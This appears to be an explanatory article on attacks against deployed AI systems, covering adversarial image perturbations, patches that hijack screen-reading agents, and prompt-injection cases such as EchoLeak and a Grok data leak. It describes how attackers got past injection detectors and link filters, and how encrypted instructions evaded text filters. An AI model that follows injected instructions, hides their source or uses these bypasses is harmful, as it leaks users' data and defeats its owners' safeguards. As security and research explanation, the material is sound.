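# Security threats to deployed AI systems: manipulated inputs, data leaks, deepfakes and detectors that miss new attacks

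## What counts as an attack on a deployed AI system, and who can carry one out?

A deployed AI system is a trained model in real use, together with the software, data, tools and people around it. Examples include a bank's fraud filter, the face check on a benefits website and an office assistant that reads email. An attack is a deliberate attempt to make such a system give a wrong result, hand over data, stop working or do something its owner has forbidden. Many attacks are break-ins through stolen passwords or unpatched servers, which threaten any computer. Others go through the model itself. The attacker supplies an image, a sentence or a sound that causes damage when the system processes it like any other input. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks through the model.

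Much of the vocabulary for attacks on AI systems now comes from Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. The taxonomy is voluntary and sets no legal standard. NIST is also preparing a Cyber AI Profile, a guide against which organisations can measure their own practice. The final version was still to come in May 2026, according to the roadmap in NIST's slides for that month's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026).

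Suppose a home insurer runs an assistant for its claims department. Policyholders send photographs of damage, and the assistant sorts them by severity. It also reads the department's email, searches the claim files, drafts replies, and can queue payments. When someone phones, a separate voice check compares the caller's voice with a stored recording before opening the account.

### Training, use and types of model

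During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a large collection of examples. When the model is in use, which NIST calls the deployment stage, the weights normally stay fixed and the model applies them to new inputs. The insurer's photo sorter was trained on old photographs that claims staff had labelled, and it now sorts new ones that nobody has labelled.

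Poisoning means tampering with a model's training data, or with the model itself before it is deployed. The attacker needs some control over the training process, which Vassilev and colleagues consider difficult to get in the real world. Attacks during use don't require that control, because the attacker only has to get an input to the trained model. The distinction is less clear for systems that keep learning from their users, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company took off Twitter in 2016 after hostile users had coached it for less than a day. "Poisoning" is also used more loosely for planting a false document in a collection that an assistant searches. This is an attack during use, because it doesn't change the model's weights.

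What an attack can achieve depends a good deal on what the model does. The photo sorter is a classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list. NIST groups classifiers with models that predict a number and calls both predictive AI, which still made up most industrial applications in early 2025. The large language model that drafts the insurer's letters is a generative model, which produces new text, images or sound.

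An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools. The surrounding software sends the model a prompt and treats part of its answer as a command, such as "open this claim file". The software carries out the command, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats the process, so the model also reads any text in the result that a stranger wrote. A fooled agent can send an email or queue a payment itself, whereas a fooled classifier produces a wrong label, and the harm depends on how the company uses it.

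### From a score to an alarm

The insurer has detectors too. A detector is a model that scores inputs and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The example in Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson from its machine-learning course, is a spam filter that gives each email a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that it is spam. Somebody then has to choose the number at which the filter acts. A legitimate email that lands in the spam folder is a false positive, and spam that reaches the inbox is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that set off the alarm:

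false positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives)

where the true negatives are the harmless emails that the filter rightly left alone.

Say the insurer tries out its email detector on 200 hostile messages and 1,000 harmless ones, with these (invented) results:

| Alarm at a score of | Hostile emails missed, of 200 | Harmless emails stopped, of 1,000 | False positive rate |
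|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 150 | 15% |
| 0.6 | 40 | 20 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 110 | 1 | 0.1% |

It is the same detector in every row. A higher threshold spares the staff false alarms and lets more attacks through, and a lower one does the reverse. The only way to improve both columns at once is to build a model that separates the two groups better. The usual measures of a classifier's quality, as Google points out, hold at one fixed threshold and change when it moves. So a seller could truthfully advertise that this detector catches 95% of attacks, and leave out that at this setting it also stops about one harmless email in seven. (How many of the alarms turn out to be real depends as well on the base rate, the share of all inputs that really are attacks.)

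The threshold matters to the attacker for a different reason. A hostile email that still looks somewhat suspicious can get through if it scores just below the threshold.

### What the attacker wants, can reach and knows

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks first by goal. An integrity violation makes the system produce a wrong output that suits the attacker, such as labeling a sound roof "severe damage". In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains information the system should withhold, such as its training data, its weights or the files it can look up. An availability breakdown keeps other people from using the service. An attacker can cause one by planting an instruction that makes an assistant do a long, pointless task before it answers anybody.

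For generative models, the taxonomy adds misuse, where the attacker is usually the system's own user and wants output that the owner has tried to block. The goals overlap in practice. Prompt injection, for example, can serve at least the first three. In this attack, a third party places instructions in content that an AI system reads, and the system obeys them. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection because it also uses "prompt injection" for some tricks that users try on a system directly.

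Attackers also differ in their access, meaning which parts of the system they can reach. Query access is the easiest to get. It lets the attacker send inputs to the system and see the outputs, as any customer can. Someone who files a claim also controls one of the inputs, the photograph. An attacker with resource control can change a document, web page or email that the system will read later. This attacker never has to log in, and the victim is often the legitimate user. Control of the model's weights is the most extensive form of access. A stranger will rarely have it over another company's running system, though a supplier or an employee might.

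Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model, which is separate from how much access they have. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its design and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and works through the ordinary interface, and a grey-box attacker falls somewhere in between. An outsider can easily know more about the model than an insider does. If the insurer built its assistant on a model whose weights anyone can download, a stranger can study those weights for months, while the insurer's own claims handlers, who can open every file, may not know which model they are using.

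Real attackers don't always need much knowledge either. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. Cases the detector could not classify confidently went to human analysts. Among 4,600 of those cases, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to get past the model, using crude methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. None of the attackers had used the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature.

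Researchers still test against white-box attackers, because a defence should hold in the worst case. The hardest test is an adaptive attack, one designed or adjusted against the particular defence it faces. Researchers have repeatedly published defences that did well against weak attacks but were later broken by stronger ones. Part of the reason is that, according to the NIST taxonomy, the widely used learning algorithms have no counterpart to the proofs behind much of modern cryptography, which show that a method is secure if certain conditions hold. Developers therefore mostly adopt a defence because it seems to work, and a new attack can show that it doesn't.

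### Outsiders, insiders and accidents

All of these categories assume an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately exclude malfunctions, and they leave ordinary cyberattacks on the underlying machines to older taxonomies. The insurer has to deal with both, because a customer whose medical details have leaked will not care much whether the leak was intentional.

The best figures on who causes such losses come from general security work. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which draws on more than 22,000 breaches, 88% of those responsible were external and 12% internal. Internal actors include contractors and interns as well as employees, but former employees count as external. A supplier counts as a "partner" only if it starts the incident, not if an outsider merely passes through its systems. Internal actors also include people who meant no harm. According to Verizon's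 *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary*, errors made up 8% of breaches and misuse of privileges only 3%. The same summary ranks the use of unauthorised AI services third among the non-malicious insider actions that data-loss software detected in 2025, with a share four times that of the year before.

These numbers cover breaches of all kinds, and the mix for AI systems may well be different. They also leave out some of the attacks that matter most here, because Verizon counts an event as a breach only when data has demonstrably reached someone unauthorised. A doctored photograph used to win a false claim would not be counted, because it discloses no data.

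The skill an outsider needs to carry out an attack is falling. Underground markets now sell ready-made AI tools for attackers, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for an expert report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

### Four threats to one assistant

One of the insurer's policyholders photographs a dry ceiling and alters the picture very slightly before sending it in. A person would still see a dry ceiling, but the photo sorter labels it "severe water damage". The altered photo is an adversarial example, an input changed on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker is an outsider with a customer account, whose goal is a wrong output and whose access is limited to a single input. The attack probably fails if an employee looks at the photo before the insurer pays.

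The next day, an email arrives that looks like a builder's quotation but contains text, invisible on the screen, instructing any AI system that reads it to forward recent claim files to an outside address. The sender has no account, knows nothing about the model, and is only guessing that an assistant will process the mail. If the assistant forwards the files, that is a prompt injection, and the victim is the employee who only wanted the inbox summarised. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the underlying weakness is that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

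An AI system can leak data without an attacker. Suppose a claims handler at an insurer saves a spreadsheet of policyholders' injuries in a folder that the assistant searches. Weeks later, a colleague in another department asks a harmless question about average payouts, and the answer includes details about three named people. A curious employee could have got the same rows on purpose, and so could an outsider who sent a hostile email. The insurer might find it hard to tell afterwards which of these had happened, but keeping the spreadsheet out of the assistant's reach is the remedy for all three.

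Someone then phones in a policyholder's voice, which software has copied from a recording. This is a deepfake, meaning synthetic or altered audio, image or video that passes for a recording of a real person or event. The voice check scores how closely the caller sounds like the policyholder and opens the account if the score is high enough. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine customers, such as those with a cold. If the caller had instead imitated the head of claims and asked an employee to release a payment, the call would have been fraud against a person with no model involved in the decision, which the NIST taxonomy does not cover.

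Against the voice check, though, the cloned voice is the same kind of attack as the altered photograph, because both are inputs made to get a wrong answer out of a model. NIST's taxonomy classes both as evasion. Its examples include the identity-checking company ID.me, which in the second half of 2020 found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures or videos of other people. If the policyholder had instead generated a convincing picture of a flood that never happened, the picture would have been a deepfake, meant to fool the staff as much as the sorter.

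One attack can also provide material for another. If the hostile email extracts recorded calls, the attacker could use them to clone voices. The insurer could add one detector for hostile emails and another for synthetic speech, but each detector is itself a model with a threshold, and an attacker can search for inputs that score just below it. Vassilev and colleagues warn that detectors built on language models can also be attacked, and that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect. An insurer that used the same language model to read and screen its email would be especially exposed to this shared failure.

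## How can a small change to an image or signal make a model err?

The insurer's photo sorter receives a picture of a dry ceiling as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. From these numbers, the model calculates a score for every label. Any change to the numbers changes the scores, usually by very little. Someone making an adversarial example looks for a change that a person would hardly notice but that changes the scores a lot. A voice recording is also a list of numbers, so an attacker can in principle run the same search against the voice check, although most of the research is on images.

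The search has an exact form. Call the picture x, its correct label y and the model's weights θ. The attacker wants the change δ that will

maximise J(θ, x + δ, y), with no pixel changed by more than ε

where J is the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Training holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to make the loss larger. An attacker who needs one particular wrong answer, such as "severe water damage", instead minimises the loss for that label.

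The limit ε is a proxy for whether a change is too small to notice, which is hard to measure. Image files usually store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets each pixel's brightness change by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. Researchers call this per-pixel cap an L∞ limit. The main alternative, an L2 limit, caps the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so it allows a large change to a few pixels.

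### Following the gradient

An attacker who has the weights can calculate the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, the direction that raises the loss and how steeply it rises. Training uses the same calculation, applied to the weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, kept only the direction and moved every pixel by the full amount allowed:

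altered picture = x + ε · sign(gradient of J at x)

The "fast gradient sign method" alters an image using a single gradient calculation. One network attacked this way misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

A single large step works well only if the gradient stays the same along the way, and it often doesn't. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) therefore took many small steps. After each one, they recalculated the gradient and moved any pixel that had passed the limit back to it. This method is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. It can also start from a random point inside the limit, in case the first starting point doesn't lead to a successful attack. One experiment used 100,000 random starting points around each picture. They argued that nearly all machine learning relies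 on gradients, so a model that withstands the best gradient attack should be hard to break by other practical means.

Both methods are old by the standards of the field, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for testing defences.

### How small changes add up

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Take a picture with 10,000 pixels, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and let every weight be either +0.02 or −0.02. A positive score means "damage" and a negative one "no damage". The attacker raises a pixel by 0.01 where its weight is positive and lowers it by 0.01 where the weight is negative, so that every pixel pushes the score the same way:

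10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2.0

If the ups and downs are random, most of the pushes cancel out. The typical total then grows with the square root of the number of pixels:

√10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.02

The attack would raise a dry ceiling's score from −1.5 to +0.5, while the random change would leave it very close to −1.5, though neither alters any pixel by more than 1% of the range. The attack moves the score a hundred times as far as the random change does here, and would move it a thousand times as far with a million pixels. This is why a model can work well despite camera noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the noise.

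Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this. The networks it examined divide the space of possible pictures into regions, and inside each region the output is exactly linear. If the explanation were right, a picture and its altered version should lie in the same region, but they lay in different ones. The networks were also less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. So the sum above shows how small changes can add up, but it probably isn't the full explanation for deep networks. The attacks work either way, since PGD only needs the gradient at each step.

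### Attacks without the weights

The insurer's customers can't calculate a gradient, because they don't have the model. One alternative is a query attack. If the system returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by repeatedly changing some pixels and checking how the score changes. If it returns only a label, the attacker can start from a picture that the model already gets wrong and gradually make it more like the intended picture, keeping each change that preserves the wrong label. Both methods may need many queries, which the owner can limit, charge for or notice.

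In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the altered picture without querying the target model. They build it on a surrogate, a similar model whose weights are public, and then send it to the target. This works to the extent that different models represent pictures in similar ways. Until recently, such pictures often failed on the strongest commercial models.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, considerably raised the success rate against multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images. Their surrogates were three public versions of CLIP, a model that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers so that a picture and its matching caption get similar numbers. The attack adjusts a source picture until its numbers resemble those of a target picture. Earlier attacks compared only the surrogate's final layer. Nie and colleagues found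 that several late layers carry similar information about meaning, so they used all of these layers and also penalised changes that worked on one surrogate but not on the others.

They tested this on ten commercial models with 1,000 pairs of pictures, making one altered picture per pair without querying the target model. The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, against 65.5% for the best earlier method. An attack counted as a success if a language model judge scored the similarity between the target's descriptions of the altered picture and the attacker's chosen picture above 0.5, which is a fairly loose standard. But the altered pictures also reduced average accuracy on specific questions from 60.7% to 16.1% across six of the models.

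The main experiment limited the change to 16/255, or about 6% of the brightness range, which a careful viewer might notice as a faint texture. On the same six models, the attack's success rate was 81.4% at this limit, 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. Letting a model reason longer before answering did not reliably protect it. With GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with a lot of reasoning, perhaps because the extra reasoning started from an image the model had already misread.

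*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tested altered pictures in the ordinary browser versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, which can differ from the model connections used in laboratory tests. In one example, all three described a panda as a dog. These examples were selected, so they don't give a success rate.

### Stickers on road signs

A pattern on a road sign has to work through a camera, from changing distances and in changing light. Physical attacks therefore usually use a strong pattern on a sticker or poster rather than tiny changes. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that such signs consistently fooled the recognition system of a commercial car. For years there was little evidence on whether other cars would fail the same way.

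For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four cars from best-selling US brands, all from model years 2023 or 2024. They drove the cars past stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs at 5 mph, on the empty roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. The signs carried printed stickers meant to hide them from the car. The stickers came from three published attack methods, which the researchers had to rebuild because none of the original teams had released its code. They developed a version of each attack on each of two public sign-detection models, hoping it would also work on the cars. Only one car recognised both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and detection model, each tested three times.

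The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations. It succeeded every time in the other two, both of which involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for attacks carried from one research model to another.

Part of the reason may be that the cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove on. Three of the four cars still registered the sign as they passed the spot. A hiding attack therefore has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign, because a single detection is enough to store it. If there are five such moments and the sticker works at each with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, it hides the sign throughout only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time. Earlier papers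 had mostly averaged the success over different distances, which would give 80%. When Wang and colleagues recalculated one of the attacks to allow for memory, its success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, even though the attacker knew the model completely.

Memory can't be the only reason. The one car without it resisted all six attacks the researchers tried on it, and the car that failed had it. The researchers had no access to the manufacturers' software and couldn't find out why. The tests were also few and slow, and the software in these cars is now two or three years old.

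The car's memory helps a fake-sign attack, because the car has to be fooled only once. In the example with five moments, the attack would succeed 99.97% of the time. The researchers didn't test fake signs on the cars, so their result is not evidence that the cars resist them. Wang and colleagues did estimate how well the two versions of one published method would work on models they had not been built for. The estimated success rate was 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for making the car see a false one.

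### Robots and agents that read the screen

Much of the recent work on physical patches concerns robots. Many new robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who sees only the beginning of a robot's task and must then leave one fixed patch in view. The patch still significantly lowered the robots' success, both in simulation and in real environments. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses a natural-looking patch meant to steer the robot towards an action the attacker chooses. One version of that attack needs no access to the model's weights, only the ability to send it inputs and observe the movements it predicts. *One Patch, Many Policies* (November 2026) describes a single patch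 designed to work across tasks and models and to disrupt how robots handle particular objects. Given the experience with cars, it would be wise to wait for tests on commercial robots before assuming they fail as often as research models.

AI agents that operate a computer often work from screenshots, so pictures on a web page become part of the model's input. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) noted that an attacker can usually control only a patch of the screen, such as an image posted on social media. They searched for pixel changes within that patch that would make the model write a harmful command, which the agent's software would then carry out.

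In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how far such an attack gets. They gave harmless tasks to five agents built on openly available models and let each visit a page containing a patch optimised on the model that agent used. They ran each of 600 cases once. The model produced the attacker's text in 84.5% of cases, and the surrounding software recognised that text as the intended action in 47.0%. In 20.3%, the attack changed something on the computer, for instance by making the agent copy a private key or delete a folder. This last figure ranged from 0% for one agent to 55.8% for another.

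These conditions favoured the attacker, who had the model's weights and knew where on the screen the patch would appear. The harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal, where the harmful command had to go. In a separate test, the patch produced the attacker's text in 11 of 12 tries at its original position and in none of 96 tries at eight other positions. A slight difference in how a web page displays on another screen might therefore stop the attack.

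### Training on attacked pictures

The most studied defence is adversarial training. At each step of training, the developer runs an attack such as PGD against the model as it currently stands, keeps the correct labels and trains on the altered pictures. In the notation used above, the developer looks for the weights θ that

minimise the average of [the largest J(θ, x + δ, y) within the limit]

The attacker's search now sits inside the developer's. This makes training slow, because every step of the inner attack needs its own gradient calculation.

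*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the results for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests each model with the same set of four attacks. The table gives the most robust model for each of three standard image collections. "Robust accuracy" is the share of images that the model still labels correctly under attack.

| Pictures | Limit per pixel | Robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered pictures | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures |
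|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 labels) | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10, the most robust model makes about thirteen times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as the best ordinary one. Part of this gap comes from their different designs. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a closely related design, the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the pictures and the limit. An insurer whose customers are nearly all honest would have to accept lower accuracy across all its photographs to resist an attack that it may rarely see.

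The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist. True robust accuracies may be lower than those listed, because an adaptive attack might succeed where the four standard ones fail. The listed accuracies also apply to only one kind of change. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard against several kinds of limit on the size of the change and found failures that testing with a single kind would have missed.

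### What a certificate guarantees

Certified robustness replaces the test with a proof. For a given image, the proof guarantees that no change smaller than a specified radius can alter the model's label, even if the change comes from an attack invented later.

One way to get a certificate is to limit how steeply the model's score can change. If a change of length 1 can never move the score by more than K, a picture with score s is safe up to a length of |s|/K. In the linear model from earlier, K is the length of the list of weights, √10,000 × 0.02 = 2, so the dry ceiling with a score of −1.5 is safe up to a length of 0.75. The attack succeeded with a change of length 1, made by changing 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each. Had the ceiling scored −3, it would have been safe up to a length of 1.5, and no attack of length 1 could have worked.

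In a deep network, K is hard to calculate precisely. Multiplying the limits of all the layers gives a valid figure, but it is often so large that the radius is too small to be useful. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built networks from layers for which the limit is tight. Their best CIFAR-10 model labelled 92.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, and for 81.7% the label was both correct and certified up to a length of 36/255. The second figure is higher than the 75.28% in the table, but it applies to much smaller changes. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, about twelve times as much. Accuracy was much lower on ImageNet. The best model for the small radius had an ordinary accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2%. For a radius of 1, the figures were 41.0% and 22.4%.

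Randomised smoothing can certify a model without any knowledge of what is inside it. The system makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each and returns the label that the model gives most often. A small change to the original barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't shift the vote by much. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of the field, explains that this amounts to another limit on steepness, one that depends only on the strength of the noise. The radius is

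R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the winning label's share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With the settings in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), σ is 0.25 and each CIFAR-10 picture needs 10,000 noisy copies for the estimate. A share of 0.8 then gives a radius of 0.21, and a share of 0.99 gives 0.58. If p is below one half, the system declines to answer. Because p comes from a sample, there is also a small chance, here at most 0.1%, that the estimate is too high and the certificate wrong. Stronger noise can extend the radius, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise.

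Both kinds of certificate guarantee only that the label will stay the same within the radius, so a certified label can still be wrong. They don't cover changes outside the radius, such as a conspicuous sticker or a photograph taken from another angle.

### Easier routes

Most attackers will probably never bother with adversarial examples, because easier methods are available. Somebody who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag. The phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues describe needed only crude tricks such as cropping. The dishonest policyholder would find it easier to generate a picture of a flood than to make an adversarial example, and the picture could also fool the staff.

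The argument is weaker when the attacker wants people to see the original picture. Someone who posts violent images to a platform needs viewers to see the violence and the automatic filter to miss it, and a change that affects only the model achieves both. Nie and colleagues tested this on four categories of unsafe pictures. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of them before the attack and 9.1% after it, and for Claude Opus 4.8 the share fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. In their main experiments, altering a picture took about four minutes on a single graphics card. A real platform would have other defences, such as reports from users. Roughly a quarter to a third of the unsafe pictures also got past these models unaltered, so a patient sender could keep trying without the attack. But someone with many pictures to post would still find a few minutes of computing worthwhile, because the attack raises that share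 to more than 90%.

Attackers can currently manipulate an agent more easily by writing the instruction on the page in ordinary words, which requires neither access to the model's weights nor an exact position on the screen. But a patch contains no readable instruction for a text filter to find, so patches may become more attractive to attackers if defences against written instructions improve.

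## How can text hidden in an email or web page take over an AI assistant?

The invisible text in the builder's quotation can take over the insurer's assistant because of the way a language model receives its input.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted to numbers. When an insurer's claims handler asks an AI assistant to summarize the inbox, the software around the model builds a prompt from the insurer's standing instructions, the handler's request and the emails, in that order. The model receives the prompt as one sequence of tokens and calculates which token should come next. Every token can influence the result, including those a stranger wrote.

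Developers usually put special markers between the parts and train the model to give the insurer's instructions more weight than a pasted email. This helps, but the markers are themselves tokens, and the model has only learned a tendency to respect them, which no part of the software enforces. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that the same model can respond differently from one run to the next, so a hostile email that fails once may work another time. Suppose an email takes over an assistant once in every fifty tries. If the attacker sends it to 100 companies and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%.

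Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after an older attack called SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs give commands to a database. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into such a command, the visitor can type SQL that changes what the command does. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that software can't screen the text very strictly either. An email may contain anything, so a program can't check it the way it checks that a date is a date.

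Training a model to ignore every instruction in a document wouldn't solve the problem, because many of those instructions are legitimate. A claims handler might ask the assistant to deal with the requests in the morning's email. The assistant should send a policyholder the copy of her own policy that she asks for, but it should refuse a request in a builder's quotation for other people's claim files. Both are polite requests for documents, so to tell them apart the assistant has to work out who is asking and whether the handler would agree.

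### The difference from a jailbreak

A user who tries to talk a model out of its rules, for example to get instructions for making a weapon, is attempting a jailbreak. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", complains that many people now use it for both.

A defence against jailbreaks may do little against prompt injection. A developer can train a model to refuse to explain how to build a weapon, whoever asks. But injected text might tell the model to forward a claim file, which a handler might also request ten times a day, so the model can't be trained to refuse every such request.

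### EchoLeak, from the email to the leak

The best-documented case in a widely used product is EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software flaws. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chat messages. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but they can get text to it by emailing an employee. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of a security company, built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Aim Labs' own account is Ravia (2025), *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

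The attack began with an email. Microsoft had a detector meant to stop prompt injections before they reached the model, but the researchers got past it by wording their instructions as requests to the human recipient, with no mention of AI. Genuine office emails often ask someone to gather information, so a detector strict enough to stop this one would probably have stopped many of those too.

Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question. Copilot then searched for relevant material and added it to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. These systems often turn each passage into a list of numbers and retrieve the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. An email about one subject would match few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one that touched on many everyday workplace subjects.

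The prompt now contained the employee's question, confidential material and the hostile email. Copilot followed the email's instructions and added the most sensitive information in the prompt to a web address. Ravia calls this a "scope violation", because text from outside the company had directed the model to the company's internal data.

Copilot couldn't send an email by itself, so the researchers used a picture to get the data out of the company. When an answer contains a picture, the employee's browser automatically requests it from a web address, and whoever runs the server there can read the whole address, including any data added to it. To prevent this, Microsoft had Copilot remove outside links from its answers and let the browser load pictures only from approved sites. But the researchers found a way of writing links that Copilot failed to remove, and an approved Microsoft service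 that would pass the request on to an outside server. They also put an instruction in the email telling Copilot not to name the email as a source, so the employee would have seen at most a broken picture.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs made it public on 11 June. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used it against customers. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

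"Zero-click" means that the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but they did have to use Copilot. EchoLeak wasn't the first demonstration of data theft by prompt injection. Willison lists examples going back to one that affected ChatGPT in April 2023. Ravia makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks either worked only if the user pointed the chatbot at a hostile page or could extract only very limited data. EchoLeak could take anything in the prompt, including the earlier conversation.

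### Three conditions for data theft

Willison argues that an attacker can steal data through an AI agent when three conditions hold together. The agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it has a way to send information out. The last condition is easy to overlook, because any web request can carry data, even one that only loads a picture. Three cases from 2025 met the conditions in different ways:

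| Case | Private data | Content from the attacker | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | An employee's emails, files and chats | An email | A picture that the browser loads |
| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT's Deep Research agent) | A user's Gmail inbox | An email with invisible text | A web address that the agent opens |
| GitHub's connector for AI agents | Private code | A problem report that anyone can file | A proposed code change that the agent submits |

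The GitHub connector met all three conditions on its own. More often, users create the combination by connecting tools from different suppliers, each of which may be harmless alone. For example, one tool reads a private calendar and another fetches web pages, and nobody has checked what an agent can do with both.

Removing any one of the conditions prevents the theft. Willison observes that companies have mostly blocked the route by which data leaves, because they can do that quickly. After EchoLeak, Microsoft also began to strip certain links and pictures from outside content. According to Reddy and Gujral, it reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts, though Copilot may then miss an email that the employee needs. None of these changes makes the model better at recognising who wrote an instruction.

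The insurer's assistant meets all three conditions by design, because it searches confidential claim files, reads email from strangers and helps to answer that email. The insurer can't remove any of these conditions without losing part of what it bought the assistant to do.

The three conditions apply only to data theft. An assistant that can queue payments could lose the insurer money after reading one hostile email, even if it has no access to private data. An attacker who wants to delete files needs only an agent that reads the instruction and can delete them.

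### New ways in and out

Microsoft's repairs didn't end the problem. On 15 June 2026, a year after EchoLeak became public, the security company Varonis published SearchLeak, another chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*, the victim had to click a link containing a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions. Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox and files without the victim typing anything.

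Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had a flaw that remained unfixed even after a warning. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes how a hostile web page could steal data from a user who asked Grok to summarise it. The page's instructions were encrypted, so filters that scan text couldn't read them. Grok decrypted them with its own tool for running code and then followed them. Without warning the user, it opened a web address to which it had added their name, approximate location, subscription tier and all their prompts in the conversation.

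Adversa AI, which sells protection for AI agents, reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a repair, and it didn't answer two further messages in August. The attack still worked on 19 August and on 20 August, when Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) appeared. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* (2024) describes a similar earlier leak of chat messages, which three volunteers reproduced at the first try. xAI closed the report of that leak because it saw no practical impact.

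Adversa AI also used the same encryption trick to jailbreak Google's Gemini. The researchers typed the prompt themselves, and Gemini produced text it would normally refuse to write. They didn't report this to Google, because its programme for reporting security flaws doesn't cover jailbreaks. By August the trick worked far less often on Gemini, though the researchers couldn't tell why.

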